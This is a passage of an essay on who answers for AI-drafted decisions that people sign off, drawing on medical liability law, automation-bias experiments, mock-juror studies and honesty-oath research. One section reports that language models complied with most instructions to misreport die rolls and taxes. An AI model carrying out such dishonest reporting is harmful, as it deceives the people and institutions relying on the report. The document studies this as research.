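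A more serious objection is that the doctor is often the only person who could have caught the mistake. The developer did not hear the patient mention penicillin. Lawton and colleagues partly agree, since they regard adding the patient's circumstances and wishes as what clinicians do best. The objection is strong for the allergy note but weak for the insulin system's poor accuracy in some ethnic groups, which the developer could have measured but the doctor could not. It would make sense to hold doctors liable for what they could have learned from the patient, and developers for how well the system performs across patients.

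That division requires a law that applies to developers. UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists the 1987 Act among the laws that already apply to medical AI in Britain. But the Medical Protection Society (MPS), which supports doctors facing negligence claims, argued in a June 2026 report that AI systems will "largely fall outside" the Act, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*. Both can be partly right, because a scanner with built-in AI is a product, but a scribe that a clinic uses over the internet probably isn't.

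The MPS also thinks doctors are "in a bind", as the magazine Pulse reported. They could face allegations of negligence for rejecting a good recommendation, or become the liability sink for following a bad one. This overstates the legal problem a little, because the test in either case is whether the doctor acted reasonably, not whether she turned out to be right. In practice, though, if she rejected a recommendation that proved correct, the patient's lawyer will find it easier to make her decision look unreasonable. According to Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, the MPS has the same concern about AI scribes. Its case is weakest there, because the doctor can check the draft against a conversation she has just had. The MPS has an interest in moving the cost of claims from its members to developers.

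The law may change. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether the 1987 Act suits software and AI, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Union has gone further with a new product liability directive that expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Lawton and colleagues would also change what the AI shows the doctor. Instead of recommending insulin, the system could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would discuss the options and choose. They think clinicians should feel much more comfortable accepting liability for a decision in which they have "genuine understanding and agency". The doctor would then make the decision instead of approving one, much as Medicare expects of a teaching physician. The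 predictions could still be wrong, and she would be no better able to tell, so the developer would have to take responsibility for them.

### Prescriptions without a signature

Some systems can act without a doctor's approval. In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers that can be abused, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that the system can renew prescriptions by itself.

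An agreement with the state gives the company permission, and a malpractice insurance policy covers the system. The policy should provide money for an injured patient, but an insurer generally pays only if someone is legally liable. A court might still have to decide whether to hold the company to the standard of a careful doctor or treat the software as a defective product.

Two hundred and fifty renewals are also a small sample. Even if the doctors found no mistakes among them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. A system that got one renewal in 300 wrong, the same error rate as the insurance company's letters, would have a 43% chance of making no errors in the 250 reviewed. Renewing a drug that someone already takes is relatively safe, so it is a sensible place to start, but the errors that matter most are probably rare ones, such as missing a new pregnancy or failing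 kidneys.

American clinics already renew many prescriptions without a doctor deciding on each one. A doctor signs a protocol that lists the drugs, the required blood tests and the reasons to refer a patient back to her, and nurses or pharmacists apply it. She answers for the protocol much as Baum and colleagues want the supervisor of an AI agent to answer for its agenda. Utah could have required a named doctor to answer for the AI system in the same way after the first 250 renewals. Patients could then have questioned a person as well as an insured company.

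The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would allow AI systems to prescribe drugs if a state authorised them and the Food and Drug Administration had approved them. The bill changes the legal definition of a prescriber but does not specify who would be liable for a wrong prescription.

The clearest precedent comes from diagnosis. Since 2018, an American company now called Digital Diagnostics has been allowed to sell a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The company accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association likewise holds, as a matter of policy, that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses.

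Together with the state boards' guidance, this gives developers an awkward incentive to require a doctor's approval. The profession expects the developer to answer for mistakes when software diagnoses patients on its own, but the boards hold the doctor responsible if she has to approve the same diagnosis. Lawton and colleagues point out that selling a system as support for clinicians is already a cheaper and quicker way to market. A developer could therefore reduce its exposure by adding an "Approve" button, even if the doctor who clicks it cannot check the diagnosis.

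## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The rules for engineers and doctors assume that a competent person will usually find the errors in work they examine. Psychologists have been testing that assumption on users of automated systems for more than thirty years. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study of pilots in a simulator. One engine was on fire, but the automated checklist called for shutting down the other one. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although their instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The gap is a sign of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine.

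### Planting errors and counting them

Researchers measure automation bias by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many the user fails to catch. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a typical experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had a computer aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six other events.

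On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Psychologists call this kind of mistake an error of commission. The students also made errors of omission, failing to notice events because the aid had not flagged them. They missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without the aid missed only 0.18. In the insurance case, an employee would make an error of commission by approving a false exclusion, and an error of omission by not noticing that the letter left out the customer's right to appeal.

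The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Those with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still mostly obeyed the wrong ones. That is discouraging for laws that rely on making reviewers aware of automation bias.

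Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In the *weak* form, which they associate with negligence, a person follows the machine without looking at easily available evidence. In the *strong* form, she sees the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, giving up the judgment she was there to exercise. They exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. If the insurance employee has no time to open the policy, the wrong letters she approves are evidence of a bad quota, not bias.

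### Doctors answering patients

The experiment most like the insurance case involved doctors approving replies to patients. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the doctors could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a typo in a medicine's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

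In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four flawed AI drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four, and 15 let the reply about the child go out without addressing the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Many of the doctors who missed an error had still edited the draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, while 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts went out unedited. So for each error, between a fifth and two-fifths of the doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would have counted these doctors as careful.

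With only 20 doctors, the figures are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could be from about 40% to 85%. All 20 also worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have overlooked the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online for a much larger experiment. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

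Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. This group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly cites the result as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes effort. The same group also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so the extra work seems to have discouraged mistaken rejections as well as justified ones. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the participants' characteristics.

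An insurance employee who queries a correct letter wastes ten minutes, but one who approves a wrong refusal may leave a customer in a damp house for the winter. A procedure that led to fewer needless queries but equally many more wrong approvals would therefore harm customers without changing the accuracy figure. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct it. The insurance employee would then only flag doubtful letters, and a colleague with no quota would correct them where necessary.

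An accuracy of 66% or 68% is only 9 or 11 percentage points above the 57% that someone would have scored by rejecting all seven figures without looking. Detection also varied widely by type of error. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that were in the table but broke one of the rules for what to count, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen.

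People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did. People who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better after adjustment for other differences, but time was a poor guide to any single judgment, since participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. A longer time in the insurer's approval log would therefore not prove that the employee had found the mistakes.

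### Specialists who judge first

Two experiments from 2026 found less automation bias among people with relevant training. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The main measure was whether the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold, which happened in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these, correct advice led the expert to fix a mistake, and in 38, wrong advice led the expert to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

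Those 38 cases are about 7% of the total, but that figure is not directly comparable with the doctors' 67%. The 67% is a share of the flawed drafts only, while the 7% is a share of all the pathologists' assessments, including many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets' figure rests on 20 cases, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Training may explain the difference, or people who become cadets may already be harder to sway.

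The pathologists and cadets also had an advantage over most signers, because they made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. Someone who has already estimated 20% notices when the AI estimates 40%. The insurance employee sees a finished letter first and has no opinion of her own to compare it with. This is another reason for her to read the claim and choose the clause before the system drafts a refusal.

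### What the catch rates mean for 300 letters a day

Suppose the insurer's system gets 2% of its letters wrong, rather than one in 300. Six of the day's 300 letters are then wrong. If the employee catches 60% of them, she signs an average of 2.4 wrong letters a day. Over 250 working days, she and the colleague who covers her holidays would sign about 600. The table repeats the calculation with catch rates from the experiments.

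| Share of errors caught | Source of the rate | Wrong letters signed per day | In 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Mistyped figures (Beck and colleagues) | 1.1 | 270 |
| 77% | Figures from the wrong year or category (Beck and colleagues) | 1.4 | 345 |
| 60% | Assumption | 2.4 | 600 |
| 35% | Students given wrong instructions (Skitka) | 3.9 | 980 |
| 33% | Doctors with flawed drafts (Biro and colleagues) | 4.0 | 1,000 |
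| 31% | Figures that broke a counting rule (Beck and colleagues) | 4.1 | 1,035 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has tested insurance staff on such letters. The burst-pipe letter probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because nothing in it looks wrong and the employee has to compare it with the policy to find the error.

Without review, 1,500 wrong letters would reach customers. Even at the doctors' rate, sign-off would stop 500 of them, which might easily justify the employee's salary. But the other 1,000 would go out with her approval on record, and she could be answerable for all of them.

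### Whether accountability improves checking

People who miss errors because they don't try hard enough might be more careful if they had to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have this effect.

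If an insurer sets a quota and a supervisor only ever asks an employee how many letters she approved, she is in practice accountable for speed, even if her name is on every letter. The students' results suggest that she would check more carefully if the supervisor regularly asked her to justify particular approvals.

Professional pilots responded differently in an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias*. Holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because they already answer to an airline and a licensing authority. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. That doesn't prove the feeling made them careful, because a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check her instruments.

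A smaller study also found a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but accuracy did not improve. The bonus was small, and most people had little chance of winning it. Participants may also have been doing their best already, in which case neither a bonus nor the threat of an interview would have helped them apply an accounting rule they did not understand.

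None of these accountability experiments had people review text from a language model, and such tests still seem to be missing. The older results may well carry over, since people are just as tempted to skip checking a letter as a gauge, but a letter can also contain a persuasive explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions using prepared answers from a language model. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether those answers were right or wrong. When answers came with sources, people relied more on the right ones and less on the wrong ones. A fluent explanation of why the exclusion applies might therefore make the employee more likely to approve the burst-pipe letter, whereas a link to the clause in the customer's policy would help her reject it.

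The insurer could also make approval take more effort. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding friction, meaning prompts that make a person reflect before following the machine. The emissions experiment suggests that rejecting the machine's output should not be the only choice that takes extra effort. If the employee had to mark the relevant clause in the policy before she could approve a refusal, approving it would take about as much work as querying it, and she would discover that the clause was missing.

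Another option is to hide output when the system is unsure of it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Hiding uncertain output reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had (false negatives).

### Why better models can be harder to review

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a visual search task similar to screening luggage. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets, but when only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. Medical Economics quotes Biro and colleagues as suggesting that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error. Four of the 18 drafts were flawed, a much higher rate than a hospital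 would tolerate in real use, so doctors who use a better system every day might well be even less vigilant.

The errors that remain in a better model's output may also be harder to spot. Suppose a new model no longer mistypes figures or copies them from the wrong column, but breaks the counting rules as often as before. Reviewers would have caught about 67% of the old model's errors if those were spread evenly over the four types that Beck and colleagues planted. They would catch only 31% of the new model's errors, even if they were just as careful.

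Customers can still be better off with a more accurate model, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the letter-writing system improves from six wrong letters a day to one, while the employee's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. She would then sign 0.7 wrong letters a day instead of 2.4. But she would stop only 0.3 a day, or one for every 25 hours of reading, down from 3.6. The insurer would pay the same wages for a twelfth of the protection, and the approval log would look the same.

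A reviewer can also make things worse by changing correct output. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce errors, and they describe its most demanding form as correcting bad output while leaving good output alone. In the emissions experiment, judging one correct figure, from a BlackBerry report, required knowing that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure. If the other 79% had been able to overrule the machine, they would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

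As the model improves, the employee can make fewer such mistakes before she does more harm than good. With six wrong letters a day and a catch rate of 60%, she prevents 3.6 wrong letters, so she must spoil fewer than 3.6 of the 294 correct ones, or about 1.2%. With one wrong letter a day and a catch rate of 30%, she must spoil fewer than one correct letter in a thousand. An employee who only queries letters is safer than one who rewrites them, because a wrong query merely causes a delay.

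*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models sometimes fail at easy tasks. It tests them on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. A model that answers a question correctly may therefore fail when someone asks again or changes a detail. This makes errors harder for reviewers to catch, because the insurer could miss some if it sent only unusual claims to its most experienced staff and let the rest through.

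The test exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, and models did better on text, which is all the letters contain. But unpredictable failures matter even if they are very rare. An employee may see the system handle 50 burst-pipe claims correctly, and the fifty-first letter can still cite an exclusion that doesn't exist. If she uses that experience to decide which letters are safe to skim, she will sometimes skim one with an error she could not have predicted.

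### Reviewers with a licence to lose

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or online workers, who lost nothing if they approved an error. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. Several of the studies it reviewed found automation bias among online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and were judging matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. All four studies that found no automation bias used such experts.

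Professionals miss errors too, as the pilots and the 20 doctors show. But those doctors knew that no child would go untreated and no medical board would read their replies. A doctor with a real patient might be more careful, or she might be less careful because her waiting room is full, no researcher is watching, and she is approving her thousandth draft rather than her eighteenth. A laboratory study cannot easily reproduce a year of accurate drafts. Beck and colleagues concede that their ten tables may have been too few to reveal the effects of fatigue.

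Doctors seemed more cautious in early trials in real clinics than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in these trials used few of the AI drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. The doctors may have felt responsible for the messages, or the drafts may have been too long and generic to send. The amount of editing does not show how many errors the doctors caught, because many doctors in the simulation edited a draft but left the dangerous part in.

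Licensed professionals do not always read what they sign. The senior lawyers in the Kansas patent case had licences and reputations at stake, yet two of them signed briefs they had not read. Such cases reach a judge only when the check fails. If a lawyer finds an invented citation and deletes it before filing, no court hears about it, so disciplinary cases cannot supply the catch rate missing from the laboratory experiments.

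## Experiments on blame, felt responsibility and honesty

A signer who misses an error may blame the machine even if a jury would blame her. How responsible signers feel is therefore separate from how much other people blame them, and neither shows whether sign-off makes anyone behave more honestly. Researchers have mostly studied the three in separate experiments, with different tasks and participants.

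### How responsible an overseer feels

In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people recruited online each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the available ones. The screen listed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. The correct action was available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

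People with one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also made the most accurate decisions, since the AI had already chosen the action for them. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in felt responsibility or accuracy. The restrictions therefore made flights measurably safer only when they left people no choice between actions. People in the one-action group could still reject the action offered, and they did so in 22 of about 700 decisions.

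This group is the closest match for a signer with only an "Approve" button, because rejecting the action did not save the drone, just as clicking "Reject" would not help the insurance customer if the letter went out anyway. If "Reject" does hold the letter back, the employee has two real options, and people in the experiment felt about as responsible with two options as with six. An insurer that wants its staff to feel responsible therefore needs a working "Reject" button more than a longer list of options.

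Feeling responsible does not reliably indicate having control, though. No choice of action could have prevented the tenth crash, so people with six actions had no more control over it than people with one. They still felt more responsible, apparently because they had seemed to have a choice. *Don't blame me* warns that designers may be tempted to exploit this by adding options that make no difference. For example, an insurer could let its staff choose between "approve", "approve with a comment" and "approve and archive", and they might feel responsible for letters they could not stop.

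People with more options also chose wrongly more often in the first nine flights, so another possible explanation is that some of them were thinking of a crash they really could have prevented.

The participants were laypeople watching videos, and no drone or parcel was at risk. They also reported their own feelings, which had no consequences for them in an online study, and they might have answered differently if a manager were reading. The experiment doesn't show whether feeling less responsible makes people careless, because participants with only one action to take had almost no opportunity to be careless.

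Participants also rated how responsible the AI and its developer were. Those who had a choice spread responsibility across themselves, the AI and the developer, and ratings of the developer were similar in every group. The paper is inconsistent about the AI. Its abstract reports no change between groups, but its results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. If the abstract is right, people with one action felt less responsible without rating the AI or the developer as more responsible. They would have been describing a small responsibility gap, whether or not philosophers would agree that one existed.

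### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the AI

The best evidence on how other people assign blame comes from mock juries. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists being sued. One radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked with an AI system, which either had or had not spotted the problem.

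The radiologist made the same mistake with the same result in every version of the brain-bleed case. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls the increase an "AI penalty".

When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI was wrong when it reported a clear scan cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. According to Brown University, people who knew that the AI made mistakes also had more sympathy for radiologists who had contradicted it.

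Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is magic and gets everything right. That fits the case of the radiologist who overruled a correct AI, but not the case where both missed the bleed. Jurors who thought the AI infallible should have excused a doctor for agreeing with it, and learning of its errors should have made them harsher, but they became more lenient. Perhaps the error rate was low enough to suggest that a bleed the AI missed must have been very hard to see.

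Either way, the signer needs a measured error rate. The insurance employee has none for the drafting system. Her employer could measure it, but the figure would also show how many wrong letters the company had expected to send.

After approving the burst-pipe letter, she is most like the radiologist whose AI made the same mistake he did. Half of the jurors still found against him, only about six percentage points fewer than when the story involved no AI. Pointing out that the AI was also wrong seems to be a weak defence, even for a radiologist who had looked at the scan.

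A follow-up experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, found that a radiologist's procedure affected how jurors judged his mistake. The 282 mock jurors all considered the same case, in which he missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other he read it both before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75% of jurors thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

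The jurors' leniency is reasonable even though the extra reading did nothing for this patient, because they were asked about the doctor's care, and a doctor who looks twice has taken more care. It becomes a problem if an organisation adds a recorded step because of how it will look in court. A hospital could require a first reading, allow ten seconds for it, and perhaps gain much of the same protection. But a first reading with enough time might prevent some errors as well as reduce the blame for them.

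### The protection in following the machine

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether agreeing with an AI protects a doctor. They recruited American laypeople, German laypeople and German doctors, because American courts use juries while German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

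Pairing the doctors who gave the same dose shows what the AI's support was worth:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American laypeople | German laypeople | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with her, whichever dose she gave. Germans also rated her higher in all four comparisons when the AI agreed, although two of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The German doctors, the group most like the people who would advise a court, gave the AI's agreement the most weight when the dose was unusual.

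These differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and every average was above the midpoint, so most people thought even the least popular decision was defensible. The answers also date from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people had much experience of AI. But like the radiology results, they imply that a nervous signer should go along with the AI. A reviewer is useful only when she disagrees with the AI, but if she disagrees and is wrong, she may be judged more harshly than if she had had no AI to consult. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, expects doctors to respond by ordering more tests, which patients have to undergo and pay for.

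None of the doctors in these stories approved a recommendation without examining it, so the experiments cannot show whether jurors would distinguish a careful approval from a rubber stamp.

### Whether feeling and blame come apart

Together, the results from the drone overseers and mock jurors suggest that a signer may feel that the machine made the decision and still be blamed for it, like someone in a moral crumple zone.

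The experiments do not measure felt responsibility and blame from others in the same setting. The overseers who felt least responsible had no real choice, and nobody else judged them. The radiologists had a free choice, but they were fictional, so researchers could not measure how responsible they felt. Jurors who watched someone press the only available button might well excuse her. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing a second group of people recordings of the tenth drone flight and having them rate the overseer's responsibility on the same scale. If observers blamed overseers with one option as much as those with six, the mismatch between blame and felt responsibility would be real.

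In a survey of the European Society of Radiology, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would bear legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. These are opinions about what will or should happen, so they do not show how a jury would divide the blame.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave differently when they instruct an AI system to do a task than when they do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35 cents, so someone who always reported a six gained 25 cents by lying.

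Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine:

- If they had to write explicit rules, stating which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest.
- If they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, about half chose the honest set.
- If they set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

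People who used the dial could easily count as dishonest, because only the last of its seven settings, at the accurate end, counted as honest. Someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals people reported instead of sorting them into honest and dishonest. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same percentages. About half of them delegated, whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. The dial therefore seems to have made its users more likely to cheat without attracting people who were looking for a way to do so.

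A claims manager configuring the insurer's drafting system is in a similar position. She would probably never write "refuse claims under exclusions that are not in the policy", but she might easily write "keep payouts as low as possible", and could say afterwards that she had never asked for a false refusal.

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which led to less cheating than the dial did. When 390 participants wrote out instructions for the die game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In the die game and a similar one about paying tax, human assistants who were told to cheat fully complied about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money, while language models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. The models were GPT-4,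 GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may refuse more often.

An employee who writes refusal letters herself can object to writing a dishonest one. If a system writes them, sign-off restores a person's chance to object, but she sees a finished letter with a plausible reason, not the instruction that produced it. Nobody in these experiments reviewed what the machine reported, so the experiments cannot show how often a reviewer would have stopped a dishonest report.

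### Choosing not to look

Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would cheat more with the vaguer methods because these offer more plausible deniability, an idea they take from older work on "moral wiggle room". *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) found that people became significantly less generous when they could leave the connection between their actions and the results uncertain.

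Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, describe the main version, in which participants chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each person $5. Knowing these payments, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. In another version, a coin toss had already determined whether the stranger's payments were swapped, so A might pay the stranger $5 and B only $1. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but about half did not. When A did pay the stranger less, only 37% chose B.

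People who did not look had a reasonable argument for taking the $6. As far as they knew, either option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5, so choosing A cost the stranger nothing on average. They can be faulted only for not finding out more when they could have. The same is true of an employee who approves a letter without reading it, since 299 in every 300 letters are good.

Clicking the button may have seemed like a nuisance, and doing nothing feels less blameworthy than doing something. Larson and Capra therefore repeated the experiment with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that hid them, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of those offered the choice preferred not to know. Only 27 people made decisions, so these percentages are rough.

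The coin-toss game is closer than the dial to what a signer does. People who left the button alone avoided finding out, while those who set the dial to "maximize profit" knew where the profit would come from and only avoided spelling it out. An optional link to the policy lets the employee avoid finding out what it says, which is another reason to display the relevant clause beside the letter.

### Whether a signature makes people honest

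If people cheat more when they can keep some distance from the result, a signature might reduce cheating by bringing them closer to it. In a famous 2012 paper that seemed to confirm this, Shu, Mazar and three colleagues reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people earned a dollar for every puzzle they claimed to have solved. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% exaggerated, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In another, a car insurer's customers reported about 2,400 more miles of driving if they signed at the top, apparently because they were more truthful.

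Governments tried the idea on their own forms. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new experiments with 5,794 people, including a repeat of the puzzle experiment with 1,235, and found no effect. Five of the seven authors had written the original paper. The team also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles on the odometer before the experiment began, which should not happen if the forms are assigned at random.

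In 2021 researchers who write the blog Data Colada reported that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) later wrote in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that a different person had tampered with the puzzle data. Eight spreadsheet rows were duplicated or out of order, and they showed an enormous effect in the expected direction. A hidden file that records the order of the spreadsheet's calculations indicated that someone had moved several of these rows from one group to another.

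Kristal and colleagues stress that their work on where to put a signature did not settle whether signing is better than not signing at all, which matters more for sign-off. They knew of two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing, one of them in the discredited paper, and neither found a difference. In a small experiment in *Collective Honesty*, 2 of 20 people exaggerated after signing at the top, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing. If two or three people had decided differently, the result would have been unremarkable. Seven larger studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also found that written promises of honesty helped, but only a little.

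The most useful evidence is *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), which compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in Britain and America. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax that went to a charity. Those who took no oath reported 82.3% of their income on average. Ten of the oaths clearly raised this share.

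The wording mattered a lot. A general promise to "provide honest information in this study" raised the average share of income declared only to 85.0%. A promise that mentioned reporting the "final income from the sorting task" raised it to 89.7%, cutting the undeclared share from 17.7% to 10.3%. An oath that said misreporting was forbidden did almost as well. Appeals to trust and empathy did little. Ticking a box worked about as well as typing out the whole sentence, which suggests that a click can be as effective as a more formal pledge if the wording is specific.

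For the insurer, this favours replacing a plain "Approve" with a statement that the employee has compared the letter with the policy. A few employees who would have clicked "Approve" without looking might open the policy rather than lie. This is an extrapolation, because Zickfeld and colleagues had people promise to be truthful about their own earnings, which they already knew. An oath cannot help an employee who reads the policy and still misses the problem. An employee with 90 seconds per letter might also make the statement falsely 300 times a day to avoid falling behind.

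## Records of how approval works in practice

When a homeowner contested a repossession, the mortgage company typically gave the court an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knew the facts of the loan. In 2010, Americans learned that a few mortgage company employees had signed these affidavits by the thousand without knowing most of those facts. They became known as robo-signers.

### Swearing to 400 documents a day

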